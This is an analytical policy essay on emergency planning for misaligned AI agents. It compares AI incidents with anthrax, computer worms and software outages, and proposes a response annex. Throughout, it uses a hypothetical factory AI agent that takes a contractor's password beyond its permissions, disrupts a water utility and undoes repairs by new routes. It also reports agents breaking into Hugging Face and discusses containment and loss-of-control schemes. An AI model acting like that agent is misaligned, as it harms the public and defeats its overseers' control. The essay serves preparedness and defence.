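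Uncertain attribution also complicates responses to human attackers. In cyber games described in a report reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. Uncertainty can therefore make people too hesitant or too hasty, and a misaligned AI agent could leave them unsure both who is behind an attack and whether more will follow.

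RAND has also simulated a crisis that combined an accident with hostile intent. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The players had to weigh restricting AI models against concentrating on particular hostile groups, which resembles the choice between hazards and threats. But their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help detect an outbreak whether it was accidental or deliberate.

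The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation the institute ran in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium. Participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China. They began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

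One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events. He also doubted that anyone could write a plan covering every scenario. People arguing for better preparation often cite the first remark, but the second matters as much, because it is a reason to develop general capabilities rather than a separate manual for each kind of AI failure. Both remarks are one person's impressions of a workshop, and the published account does not describe what the teams decided.

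Tkeshelashvili and colleagues judge in their later report on warning signs that loss of control over AI is more likely to emerge gradually than suddenly. A two-hour exercise that opens with deaths in Los Angeles is poorly suited to testing whether officials would notice a gradual loss of control, or when they would decide it had become an emergency.

### What governments rehearse

Governments' own exercises more often start with a human attacker. The first American federal exercise with AI companies, in June 2024, simulated a cyberattack on a system that uses AI. Participants said such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Two years later, members of Congress worked through AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, *Lawmakers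 get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, 2026). DiMolfetta's article appeared a day after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Britain's largest exercises closely follow the traditional division between hazards and threats. UK Defence Journal's *UK to hold largest home defence exercise in decades* reports that the government has completed Exercise Pegasus, its biggest pandemic simulation. In 2027, ministers and hundreds of officials will take part in ALBISTON SHADOW. Defence Online (2026) describes it as a test of preparedness for hybrid attacks, which combine military and other methods. This is modest evidence that the categories influence what governments practise, though Britain's recent experience of a pandemic and its worries about hostile states could explain the choice more simply. Much of what officials practise in 2027 could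 also help them respond to an AI agent that disrupts the water supply.

The G7 countries may come closer to rehearsing an AI failure. In October 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reported that finance ministers had approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI. The official communiqué, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, was vaguer: ministers and central bank governors reported discussing the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk and how to strengthen their "collective preparedness". The news agency thought this only partly confirmed earlier reports of exercises. If the exercises go ahead, the organisers could easily test the division between hazards and threats by telling half the players that criminals had shut down the payment system and the other half that a bank's own AI agent had done it.

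### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies are also preparing for a catastrophe, but mainly for its political aftermath. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow a large-scale event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

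The planning includes worst-case scenarios but is mainly about educating members of Congress. The executives believe regulation cannot pass now and want to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. They know the technology well, but they are unnamed, and their agreement doesn't show how likely such an event is.

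A day later, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* said the companies were running scenarios of "a runaway AI wreaking havoc". The original story was broader. In it, the disaster could begin with a swarm of rogue agents escaping from a company's internal tests or with a person misusing an already available model. Curi expected arguments over blame in both cases, so the difference between a malfunction and an attack may matter less to the companies' political planning than AI's involvement.

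This kind of planning would do little for the water utility, whose engineers need the developer's help to find and stop the agent. A developer could practice giving that help in an afternoon by arranging for a utility to call without warning and timing how long it takes to switch off a test agent.

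## Pandemics, computer worms and software outages as earlier mixed cases

Governments faced dangers that combine features of hazards and threats long before AI agents began breaking into computers. A disease outbreak can be natural, accidental or deliberate. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can do far more damage than its author wanted, and a bad software update can at first look like sabotage. Looking at how governments handled these dangers helps test the claim that they do not plan for misaligned AI because it fits neither category.

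### Anthrax in the post

On 4 October 2001, officials confirmed that a man in Florida had inhalational anthrax, the first case in the United States in more than 25 years. Anthrax occurs naturally in soil and animals. *Collaboration Between Public Health and Law Enforcement* (Butler, Cohen and colleagues, 2002) recounts that officials first investigated the case as a public health matter. They also told the police early because the disease was rare, it was a known potential weapon, and the attacks of 11 September had happened less than a month before.

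Investigators established within days that the anthrax outbreak was deliberate. *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism* (Perkins, Popovic and Yeskey, 2002) reports that they had found spores at the patient's workplace by 6 October. On 15 October a threatening letter containing anthrax reached a Senate office building, which the police had to treat as a crime scene. Finding the culprit took far longer. The Justice Department (2010) closed the case after more than 10,000 interviews on six continents, confirming its earlier finding that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, so no court tested that conclusion. Doctors did not need to know who had sent the letters, and by January 2002 a federal stockpile team had delivered 3.75 million antibiotic tablets.

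The criminal and medical investigations ran at the same time. In several places an FBI agent or police officer interviewed patients together with an epidemiologist, since each might notice clues that the other would miss. From 12 October the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, also posted a senior epidemiologist to the FBI. Patients may hide illegal drug use from the police in a joint interview, but separate interviews can produce conflicting answers that damage a prosecution.

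A 1998 CDC workshop had led to the drug stockpile and a network of laboratories that tested more than 121,700 specimens during the outbreak. GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2003), a report by Congress's auditors, found that earlier planning had helped local officials, but that they had not foreseen how much coordination they would need and lacked some of the necessary agreements. CDC admitted that it had not been fully prepared to manage the federal health response.

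Officials made a serious mistake at the Brentwood postal centre in Washington. They did not recognise the anthrax danger to its staff in time, partly because no postal workers had fallen ill in Florida or New York. Four employees developed the disease and two died. Perkins and colleagues suggest that the spores in the later letters may have spread more easily through the air, although different conditions, such as moisture, could also explain the change. They point out that the risk from a natural disease generally stays constant once people understand it, whereas a perpetrator can change the risk from an attack. Brentwood therefore supports the claim that methods can fail when planners reason from past cases, but it is not an example of a government ignoring a danger.

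A wrong first guess about the cause of an outbreak can hide a crime. In an earlier attack, in the mid-1980s, a religious cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella. Investigators thought the outbreak was natural and learned otherwise only after the cult's leader accused other members. The health investigators had no reason to hand over a case that looked like ordinary food poisoning.

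### A procedure for not knowing the cause

After 2001 the two agencies turned their improvised cooperation into a procedure. CDC's *Criminal and epidemiological investigation handbook* (2006) explained each side's methods to the other. By 2008, according to CDC, 212 people had taken pilot courses in joint investigation.

The central rule in the FBI and CDC's *Joint Criminal and Epidemiological Investigations Handbook* (2015) is that health officials and police should share information before anyone has confirmed an attack. The procedure works roughly as follows:

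1. Either side notices a trigger, such as plague in a place where it does not normally occur, or a suspect with equipment for growing bacteria.
2. The two sides compare what they know, in person or by telephone, and rate the incident as no threat, a possible threat or a likely threat.
3. If there is no threat, health officials carry on alone. A likely threat leads to a joint investigation, and a possible one to either joint or separate investigations.
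4. In joint interviews, patients get a chance to speak to the health official in private.

Officials can change the rating as evidence arrives, so an early mistake need not last.

The wider federal plan has a similar structure. FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex* (2008) already covered terrorism and natural outbreaks in one document. Its replacement, FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), has a base plan for most biological incidents and a branch plan for intentional ones. The health department leads the medical response, and the FBI leads the law enforcement response to a suspected attack. Officials must treat suspected terrorism with a biological weapon as real "until otherwise determined".

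A default like that would suit the case of the factory's AI agent. If somebody undoes a repair through a second account, the water utility's engineers could treat it as an intrusion, call investigators at once, and reclassify it later. But the default only helps once somebody is suspicious, and nobody was suspicious in Oregon.

Uncertainty about the origin of Covid-19 did not keep it out of emergency management. Intelligence agencies have disagreed about whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory accident, but governments vaccinated people without waiting for an answer. The pandemic was also the first biological incident to receive a nationwide declaration under the Stafford Act.

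### Two worms that went further than expected

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the early internet. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he wanted to expose weak security and had designed the worm to use little computing time. It checked whether each computer already had a copy and normally moved on if it did. Administrators could have protected their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He underestimated how often each computer would be checked. Copies piled up until machines crashed. A friend helped him send out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

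The case was mixed because Morris meant to enter the computers but apparently not to disable them. He had also made the worm hard to remove, so it was more than an innocent experiment gone wrong. The court upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access but did not have to prove he intended the damage. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

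No emergency service took charge of the response to the Morris worm. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) reports that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers and that university experts did most of the work of removing it. At most sites, removal took two days. The documents in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) credit an "old boy network" of computer scientists rather than government staff. One warning posted from Harvard, probably by Morris's friend, took 26 hours to reach MIT.

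The joint plan came afterwards, when the Defense Department proposed a round-the-clock national coordination centre. Its research agency, DARPA, set up a prototype at the Software Engineering Institute. A review meeting also recommended a separate emergency telephone system, because programmers had sent out the fixes over the same network the worm was attacking.

NotPetya, in June 2017, was much more clearly an attack. It entered Ukrainian companies through a hijacked update to tax software, then spread to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. Its ransom demand made it look at first like ordinary crime, but victims could not recover their files by paying. In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. Ukraine was the apparent target, but it remains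 unclear how far the attackers meant the worm to spread.

By then governments had plans for cyber incidents. A 2016 US directive divides the response between the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, and Britain opened its National Cyber Security Centre the same year. The losses were still enormous, but these arrangements let the cyber authorities begin work without settling whether the damage outside Ukraine was deliberate.

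Insurers argued about that damage for years. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded warlike acts. In 2023 a New Jersey appeal court sided with Merck, and the parties settled in January 2024. The dispute is a useful precedent for AI because the lawyers argued more about how to classify the event than about what had happened.

### Outages that looked like attacks

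On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Within hours CrowdStrike said that this was not an attack, and it could be confident because it could examine its own update. It withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

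The software engineers claimed the outage as theirs almost at once. The official US definition of a cyber incident already covered malfunctions as well as attacks. Britain later added an entry for digital resilience failure to its register, and the UK government says the entry builds on lessons from the outage.

The outages of November 2026 were harder for the public to interpret because so many came together. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the main ones:

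| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft email and workplace tools | A server upgrade failure, traced to a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration network, which grounded flights for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple services | An internal update |
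| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency | Maintenance, including security patches |

The government said it had "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of its own. Most of these explanations came from the organisations whose systems had failed, and finding no evidence of an attack does not prove there was none. But the stated causes are ordinary, and nothing in the public record contradicts them.

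Not every disruption that month was a bug, since somebody also broke into an unclassified CIA system. McMillan (2026), in *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, reported that AI had made it difficult to tell security threats from the constant updates meant to fix them. The director of national intelligence said that some National Security Agency systems failed to restart after staff patched weaknesses that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language. CrowdStrike's failure also began with a security product, so in both cases a defence against threats became a hazard.

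The factory's agent uses a real password and ordinary commands, so an outage it caused could easily look like the result of a bad update. Engineers would check their own recent changes first, since those cause many outages, and might lose an hour before looking for an intruder.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most of what makes the factory's agent awkward to classify has happened before in some form, though never all in one case.

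| Feature of the agent | Disease | Worm | Software outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does harm that nobody wanted | In natural and accidental outbreaks | In part, with the Morris worm | Yes |
| Acts beyond its maker's control | Yes, if it has a maker | Yes | No |
| Returns after a repair | Yes | Yes, by routes its author built in | No, unless the fault remains |
| Works out a new method when blocked | No, but mutation can have a similar effect | No | No |
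| Chooses targets that serve a goal | No | Only by its author's rules | No |

Disease is a better precedent than the official definitions suggest. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, although the Department of Homeland Security's glossary treats natural hazards as non-adaptive. FEMA warns in its annex that improper use of these drugs is speeding up resistance. Planners have therefore dealt for decades with a mindless hazard that adapts. However, resistance depends on chance mutations that spread because they help the bacteria survive, and laboratories can often detect a resistant strain in patient samples before it becomes common. The factory's agent found a second account in less than an hour, and it could carry out steps that are useful only in combination, such as searching for a password now in order to return later.

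The Morris worm also reinfected a computer after a repair. One laboratory had closed the worm's route through the computer's mail program, but the worm had three other ways in, and programmers found one of them later that morning. OpenAI had a similar experience with its agents in July 2026. But Morris had written all four routes in advance, so once programmers had taken the worm apart, they could list everything it would try. Nobody can yet produce such a list for an advanced AI agent. Some malicious software stays inactive when it detects an analyst's test machine, which resembles an AI model behaving better under evaluation, but a programmer had to write that check.

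Outages are the weakest precedent because a crashed computer, though it may be tedious to fix, does not try to undo the fix. They are mainly useful as practice in finding a cause while the public suspects an attack.

The anthrax procedure helps only while officials do not know whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Once they find out, the case belongs to a familiar category. Officials could know every fact about what the factory's agent did and still disagree about whether to call it an accident or an attack. The Morris and Merck cases are closer to the factory case, and in both a court settled the question for one legal purpose, years after the emergency had ended.

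### Whether a poor fit explains missing plans

The United States has had a joint plan for natural and deliberate outbreaks since at least 2008, so the difficulty of classifying misaligned AI as a hazard or a threat is not enough to explain why a government has no plan for it. That difficulty could still contribute, for example by leading each agency to think that the case belongs to another.

The best counterargument is that much of the joint planning came only after something had gone wrong. The joint handbook followed the anthrax letters, the coordination centre followed the Morris worm, and Britain's register entry followed the CrowdStrike failure. Perhaps agencies put off planning for events that do not fit the division between hazards and threats until a disaster forces them to cooperate. But these are a few famous cases, and governments often improve their plans for ordinary floods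 only after a bad one. When the Morris worm spread in 1988, nobody was in charge of security for the internet as a whole, so a plainly malicious worm would have caused the same confusion. The laboratory network and the drug stockpile were already in place before the anthrax letters.

Getting the right expertise may be harder for a government than classifying an incident as a hazard or a threat. In the anthrax case, the government already had capable health and police agencies and mainly had to connect them. But much of the knowledge needed to deal with misaligned AI belongs to its developers, just as university programmers understood the Morris worm better than officials did. After the 1988 worm, the government's reviewers advised it to maintain its ties with those programmers, whose trust it would need. AI companies have commercial secrets to protect and legal liability to limit, so a government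 may need written agreements on access and disclosure before it can rely on their help.

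## Whether planning for consequences makes the cause unimportant

Two hundred thousand people without water need tankers and bottled supplies whether a digger, a criminal or an AI agent stopped the pumps. An emergency planner could therefore agree that misaligned AI counts as neither a hazard nor a threat and still see no reason to change any plans.

### The case for ignoring the cause

British practice rests on this argument. The UK government accepts in its guide to the 2026 register that it cannot perfectly predict how risks will unfold, so it prepares for the consequences that many of them share, "regardless of their cause". Several of its measures do not depend on knowing the cause of an emergency. It keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for use in any emergency. It also suggests that businesses work out the least water they can manage on and that critical sites have working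 backup generators.

Planning for consequences also works well when planners don't know how likely each cause is. Suppose ten unrelated causes could each cut off a town's water, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year. A fleet of tankers would be useful in about 9.6 percent of years, while a plan written only for AI agents would be useful in 1 percent. If the chance of an outage caused by AI were really three times as high, the tankers would still be useful in only about 11.4 percent of years. An official buying tankers therefore has little need for an estimate for AI, which helps because neither of the usual methods produces a good one.

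In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) makes a wider case for preparing, starting from Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable, however good the safety devices, in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and whose failures spread too fast to stop. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems, so Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to happen regularly, though most would fall far short of catastrophe. Jackson thinks countries that can absorb these incidents at lower cost will gain an advantage. In one invented example, a country gets advanced AI later than its rival but bears 5 percent lower costs from AI incidents, and eventually overtakes it. This gives even a government that cares mainly about growth a reason to prepare.

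Most of the measures Jackson recommends work even when nobody knows who or what caused the incident. A government can't impose sanctions until it knows whom to punish, but being able to run pumps by hand helps a utility whether the culprit is a hostile state, a criminal or an AI agent acting on its own. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise looked for no-regret measures for the same reason. The money is also not wasted if the AI danger never arrives. Better biosecurity, for example, would still help with natural outbreaks.

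For the people at the taps, I would call this case close to decisive.

 

But Jackson claims only that most such measures work whether or not the cause is known, and excludes both the most extreme dangers and approaches aimed solely at prevention. The paper also describes several jobs for utilities and local emergency managers that do depend on the cause. The water outage shows where these jobs arise.

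### Prevention and warning

Supporters of all-hazards planning accept that prevention depends on the cause, since a flood wall does not stop a burglar. When the cause is an AI agent, the best place to prevent the outage is the factory, rather than the place where the outage happens. The utility can cancel old passwords and separate its pump controls from other networks, which also keeps out human intruders, but only the factory can restrict the agent. A town's emergency budget cannot pay for better security there. Jackson uses "security externality", a term from research on terrorism, for cases where a firm's actions create a vulnerability elsewhere in the economy.

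Stix and colleagues propose limiting where and for what purpose a company deploys an AI system, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. The factory's agent needed a purchasing account to buy water, but it did not need access to a shared folder containing a contractor's password. They chose these limits because researchers disagree about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. A manager can apply the limits without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve or whether to call it a hazard or a threat.

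Stix and colleagues also expect commercial pressure to loosen the limits until a single malfunction could cause a disaster, and conclude that one probably will eventually. This is reasonable if the chance of a malfunction never falls to zero, but the disaster could be a long way off. A steady chance of one in 1,000 a year would mean an average wait of 1,000 years. Even so, the conclusion is a good reason to plan for when the limits fail. They call for emergency response plans that are easy to carry out, but do not provide one.

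Warning depends on the cause too. A river gauge can warn everyone downstream, whereas the signs that an agent is collecting passwords are in the factory's own logs. Jackson suggests that local emergency managers learn where firms use AI that could affect outsiders, much as they already learn where firms store dangerous chemicals. Jackson also suggests that they get to know the firms using such AI, so that somebody calls when things go wrong. A council couldn't keep track of every AI office assistant, but it could ask about agents connected to a utility.

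Zhang and colleagues recommend dedicated channels between developers and the authorities, and that computing providers monitor for AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Somani and colleagues point out that any such arrangement has a gap because people can run and modify open models with little oversight, possibly with no developer watching.

The deadline for reporting an incident can also depend on how the incident is classified. According to Zhang and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code gives developers two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure" and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If an AI agent disrupts a water supply that engineers can restore, the disruption may not count as irreversible. The five-day deadline would then apply, even if the agent returned within the hour.

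### Stopping the agent

Jackson observes that a power cut caused by AI may look like one caused by a thunderstorm, but removing trees from the wires will not end it, because somebody has to shut down the system responsible. At the water utility, the cause determines whom to call. Staff would call a repair crew for a burst main and the police for a human intruder, but the quickest way to stop the agent is to reach a manager at the factory, whose number would not be in an ordinary emergency plan.

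Responders also need the authority to act. They can usually cut the power to a burning building to protect themselves. Disconnecting a data centre because one customer's agent may be interfering with some pumps is much harder to justify, since another customer may be a hospital. Jackson warns that working out what to shut down could be "impossible on any disaster-relevant timeline" unless responders and local AI firms have prepared for it. He recommends that data centres develop ways to isolate one customer's system.

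Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, offers the most detailed scheme for this stage. It covers cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and divides them into those where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and those where it would be "impossible". Only the extremely costly cases need a response plan, since in the others no response would succeed. Gruetzemacher then divides the extremely costly cases again:

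| Type | Typical cause | Suitable response | When to lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Systems that interact faster than people can supervise them | Automatic circuit breakers, like trading halts on a stock exchange | Soon, after checks |
| Adversarial | An AI system that intentionally undermines human control | Deliberate steps of increasing severity, each authorised by officials | Only after officials verify that the threat has gone |

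The division between hazards and threats has reappeared inside a category made only for AI, again because an adversary adapts to the response.

The factory's agent is as hard to classify here as it was in the official glossaries. It was trying to get water and did not set out to undermine anyone's control, so it is not clearly adversarial. But a circuit breaker that reset itself after an hour would have let it back in. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the two types overlap and leaves detection and verification out of the scheme, so responders would have to work out for themselves which type they faced.

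Until the engineers know the cause, they should assume they face an intruder that can adapt. If they are wrong, the utility will have run its pumps by hand for a night unnecessarily, which is less harmful than wrongly assuming a simple fault and losing the town's water again. Drastic measures need a stronger justification because they can do more damage. Gruetzemacher suggests restricting infrastructure only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the restriction would cause. By that test, nobody should shut down a region's networks to save one town's water.

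General preparation helps even with a task as specific as containing a dangerous AI system. Officials will hesitate to disconnect networks if doing so stops deliveries of food and medicine. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that stronger supply chains and backup power make leaders more willing to contain such a system. These preparations would also be useful after a flood.

### Restoring the water

The cause affects the order in which the engineers should work, because the factory's agent undoes repairs. Suppose each restart takes six hours and the agent, while it still has access, ruins four restarts in five. The engineers would need five attempts on average, or 30 hours. If they first spent four hours shutting the agent out, one restart would be enough and the water would return after ten hours. After a storm, spending those four hours would only delay the repair.

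Manual operation considerably weakens this objection to all-hazards planning. Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators keep ways to work without AI, including older or manual methods. If the utility can disconnect its control system and send staff to turn the pumps on by hand, it can restore at least some water before anyone identifies the intruder. The same fallback works after a faulty update or a criminal attack. It is expensive, though, because the utility must maintain equipment it seldom uses and employ people who remember how to use it.

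The cause also affects whether responders can trust their own software. An emergency manager might use an AI system to send tankers where people most need them, and an engineer might use another to search the control system's logs. After a storm, they have no special reason to distrust either tool. But if an AI agent has been inside the utility's network, it may have altered the records those tools rely on, and a tool built on the same model as the agent may share its faults. The tools may still be sound, but the town has to wait while someone checks them.

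It is not yet clear how useful such tools are, even when they work as intended. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues say more research is needed on whether large language models can effectively support emergency management. Tools can also refuse to help, as Hugging Face found. A utility could reasonably keep a tool from a second developer, paper maps and a telephone list as backups. Jackson is most concerned about communications, and expects areas with a fallback to do much better than those that depend entirely on AI to coordinate their response.

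### Deciding that the emergency is over

A flood is over when the water has gone down and the forecast is clear. With the factory's agent, running taps are poor evidence that the emergency has ended, because they were also running after the first repair. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI system from removing the threat it poses, and warns that lifting restrictions after containment but before the threat is removed puts everyone back in the original danger. The paper recommends restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them.

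For the utility, that could mean restoring the supply on the first day but keeping the pump controls off other networks for a week. During that week, the factory would confirm that it had switched off the agent, the developer would look for the same behaviour among its other customers, and the utility would search for accounts or instructions that the agent had left behind. Jackson calls this work clearing "information debris". The townspeople would consider the emergency over long before the engineers did. Under a plan that measured recovery only by the number of working taps, the emergency would also end before this work was finished.

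The label matters again when investigators ask what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend blameless inquiries, in which staff can describe their mistakes without fear of punishment, followed by exercises based on real incidents and near misses. That is good practice after an accident, but if the police are treating the outage as a crime, the contractor who left the password in a shared folder has good reason to say nothing. The blameless and criminal inquiries would need rules about what they share with each other, as health officials and the FBI did for anthrax.

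The objection therefore holds for relief and much of restoration, but not for restricting the agent, finding its operator or deciding that it will not come back. These are only a few tasks, but a plan that omits them could leave the town relying on water tankers for days longer than necessary.

### Four remedies

Governments could deal with those tasks in at least four ways.

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would miss |
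|---|---|---|
| Treat the case as a threat | Planners expect adaptation and bring in investigators early | The operator is a potential helper, and there may be no culprit |
| Treat it as a technological accident | Attention goes to design, supervision and the firms responsible | The fault may come back by another route |
| Create a third category | The case gets its own entry, data and budget | Responders must identify the cause before they can use it |
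| Keep general plans and add an annex with a named lead | Existing services get instructions for the few tasks that differ | Prevention at the source, and cases where no response would work |

Wasil and colleagues treat loss of control over AI as a national security threat. They draw on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness because experts in those fields prepare for dangers whose nature and timing are uncertain. In Britain, classing it as a threat would also mean estimating its likelihood over a shorter period of two years. The main drawback is secrecy, since security agencies tend to restrict access to what they know. Treating an AI developer as a suspect could also lead its lawyers to delay its call to the authorities.

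Classifying the case as an accident would make that call easier, and the literature offers some support for doing so. Stix and colleagues classify misalignment as a type of malfunction, alongside ordinary software failures. Safety engineers could also contribute directly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that AI companies share the accident scenarios they develop with governments, which could use them to write response plans and design exercises. The drawback is that people usually assume a repaired fault stays repaired, and the plan would have to correct that assumption explicitly.

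A third category for dangers that are neither hazards nor threats would at least make misaligned AI visible in a register, but it needs a definition, and researchers have not agreed on one. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Eight of those described great but limited damage, and four described human extinction.

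Most of the proposed definitions of loss of control would exclude the factory's agent. Stix and colleagues set their lower limit at about $1.4 billion in damage, based on the threshold at which the 2011 US national assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national event. Its threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was only $100 million. A water outage that cost $500 million could therefore have qualified for the national list as an attack but would be too small to count as loss of control under Stix and colleagues' definition. Gruetzemacher's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and the factory could regain it with a switch.

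Even a perfectly defined third category would be hard to use on the first night of an incident. The utility's engineers would not know whether a criminal, a bad update or an AI agent was responsible, and they would have one more possibility to rule out before opening the right plan. The category would be more useful afterwards, for counting incidents and deciding where to spend money.

The annex is the best of the four because responders can use it before they know the cause. It would also fit the existing structure of American emergency plans. Chatham House recommends something similar for international organisations, with modular tools that add material on AI crises to existing frameworks. Its example is the Financial Stability Board, whose arrangements for coordinating in a crisis could extend to financial shocks involving AI.

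For a water utility and its local emergency services, a useful annex might fit on a few pages:

- a trigger that engineers can observe, such as a disruption that returns by a new route after a competent repair
- one named official who contacts the firm running the agent, its developer and any computing provider
- an instruction to assume that the cause can adapt until the evidence suggests otherwise
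- a list of the AI tools that responders should check or stop using, and what replaces them
- the conditions for ending the emergency, and the person who decides that they have been met

Human intruders would also set off the trigger, but this does no harm because the first steps are the same. The trigger avoids a problem that Somani and colleagues identified, the lack of an agreed threshold for an emergency response. The named official would not take over the jobs of the police, the utility or the agency that delivers water. In Britain, the Cabinet Office is a natural place to find this official, since it now houses both the AI Security Institute and the national register. An American annex would have a less certain basis, because the president has told officials to move away from all-hazards planning.

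China's experience suggests that such instructions can work without a decision about intent. Zhang and colleagues report that in early 2026 regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies. A warning in an official database of software vulnerabilities listed "misleading instructions, configuration defects, or malicious takeover" as possible causes of unauthorised actions, so it covered user mistakes, technical faults and attacks together. An industry alliance then advised organisations to monitor agents for abnormal behaviour and shut down any risk they found. The harm was limited, so the episode tested precautions more than emergency response.

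China's four phases would also make a sensible outline for an annex. Zhang and colleagues fill them with measures for developers, such as testing for dangerous abilities before an emergency and restricting access to a model during one. Water companies would need different measures, because they cannot restrict a model somebody else owns. Somani and colleagues also direct much of their advice to developers, who they say should agree on when to escalate a problem, train staff to do so, and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. An annex would connect those preparations to water company staff.

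An annex can easily go unread. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses preparedness partly by whether an emergency plan covers AI and whether agencies have explicit arrangements to work together, have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and review incidents afterwards. These are reasonable minimum requirements, but a government could meet them all with a thin plan and one exercise. The annex would also need revision at least once a year because the technology changes so quickly, and its telephone numbers would need updating more often.

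No response annex would help in the cases that Gruetzemacher calls impossible. The paper proposes making them less likely in advance, for example by ensuring that people can physically shut down large power stations and that no software can override the shutdown. Engineers would have to build in these controls years before an emergency, so the requirement belongs in the rules for power companies.
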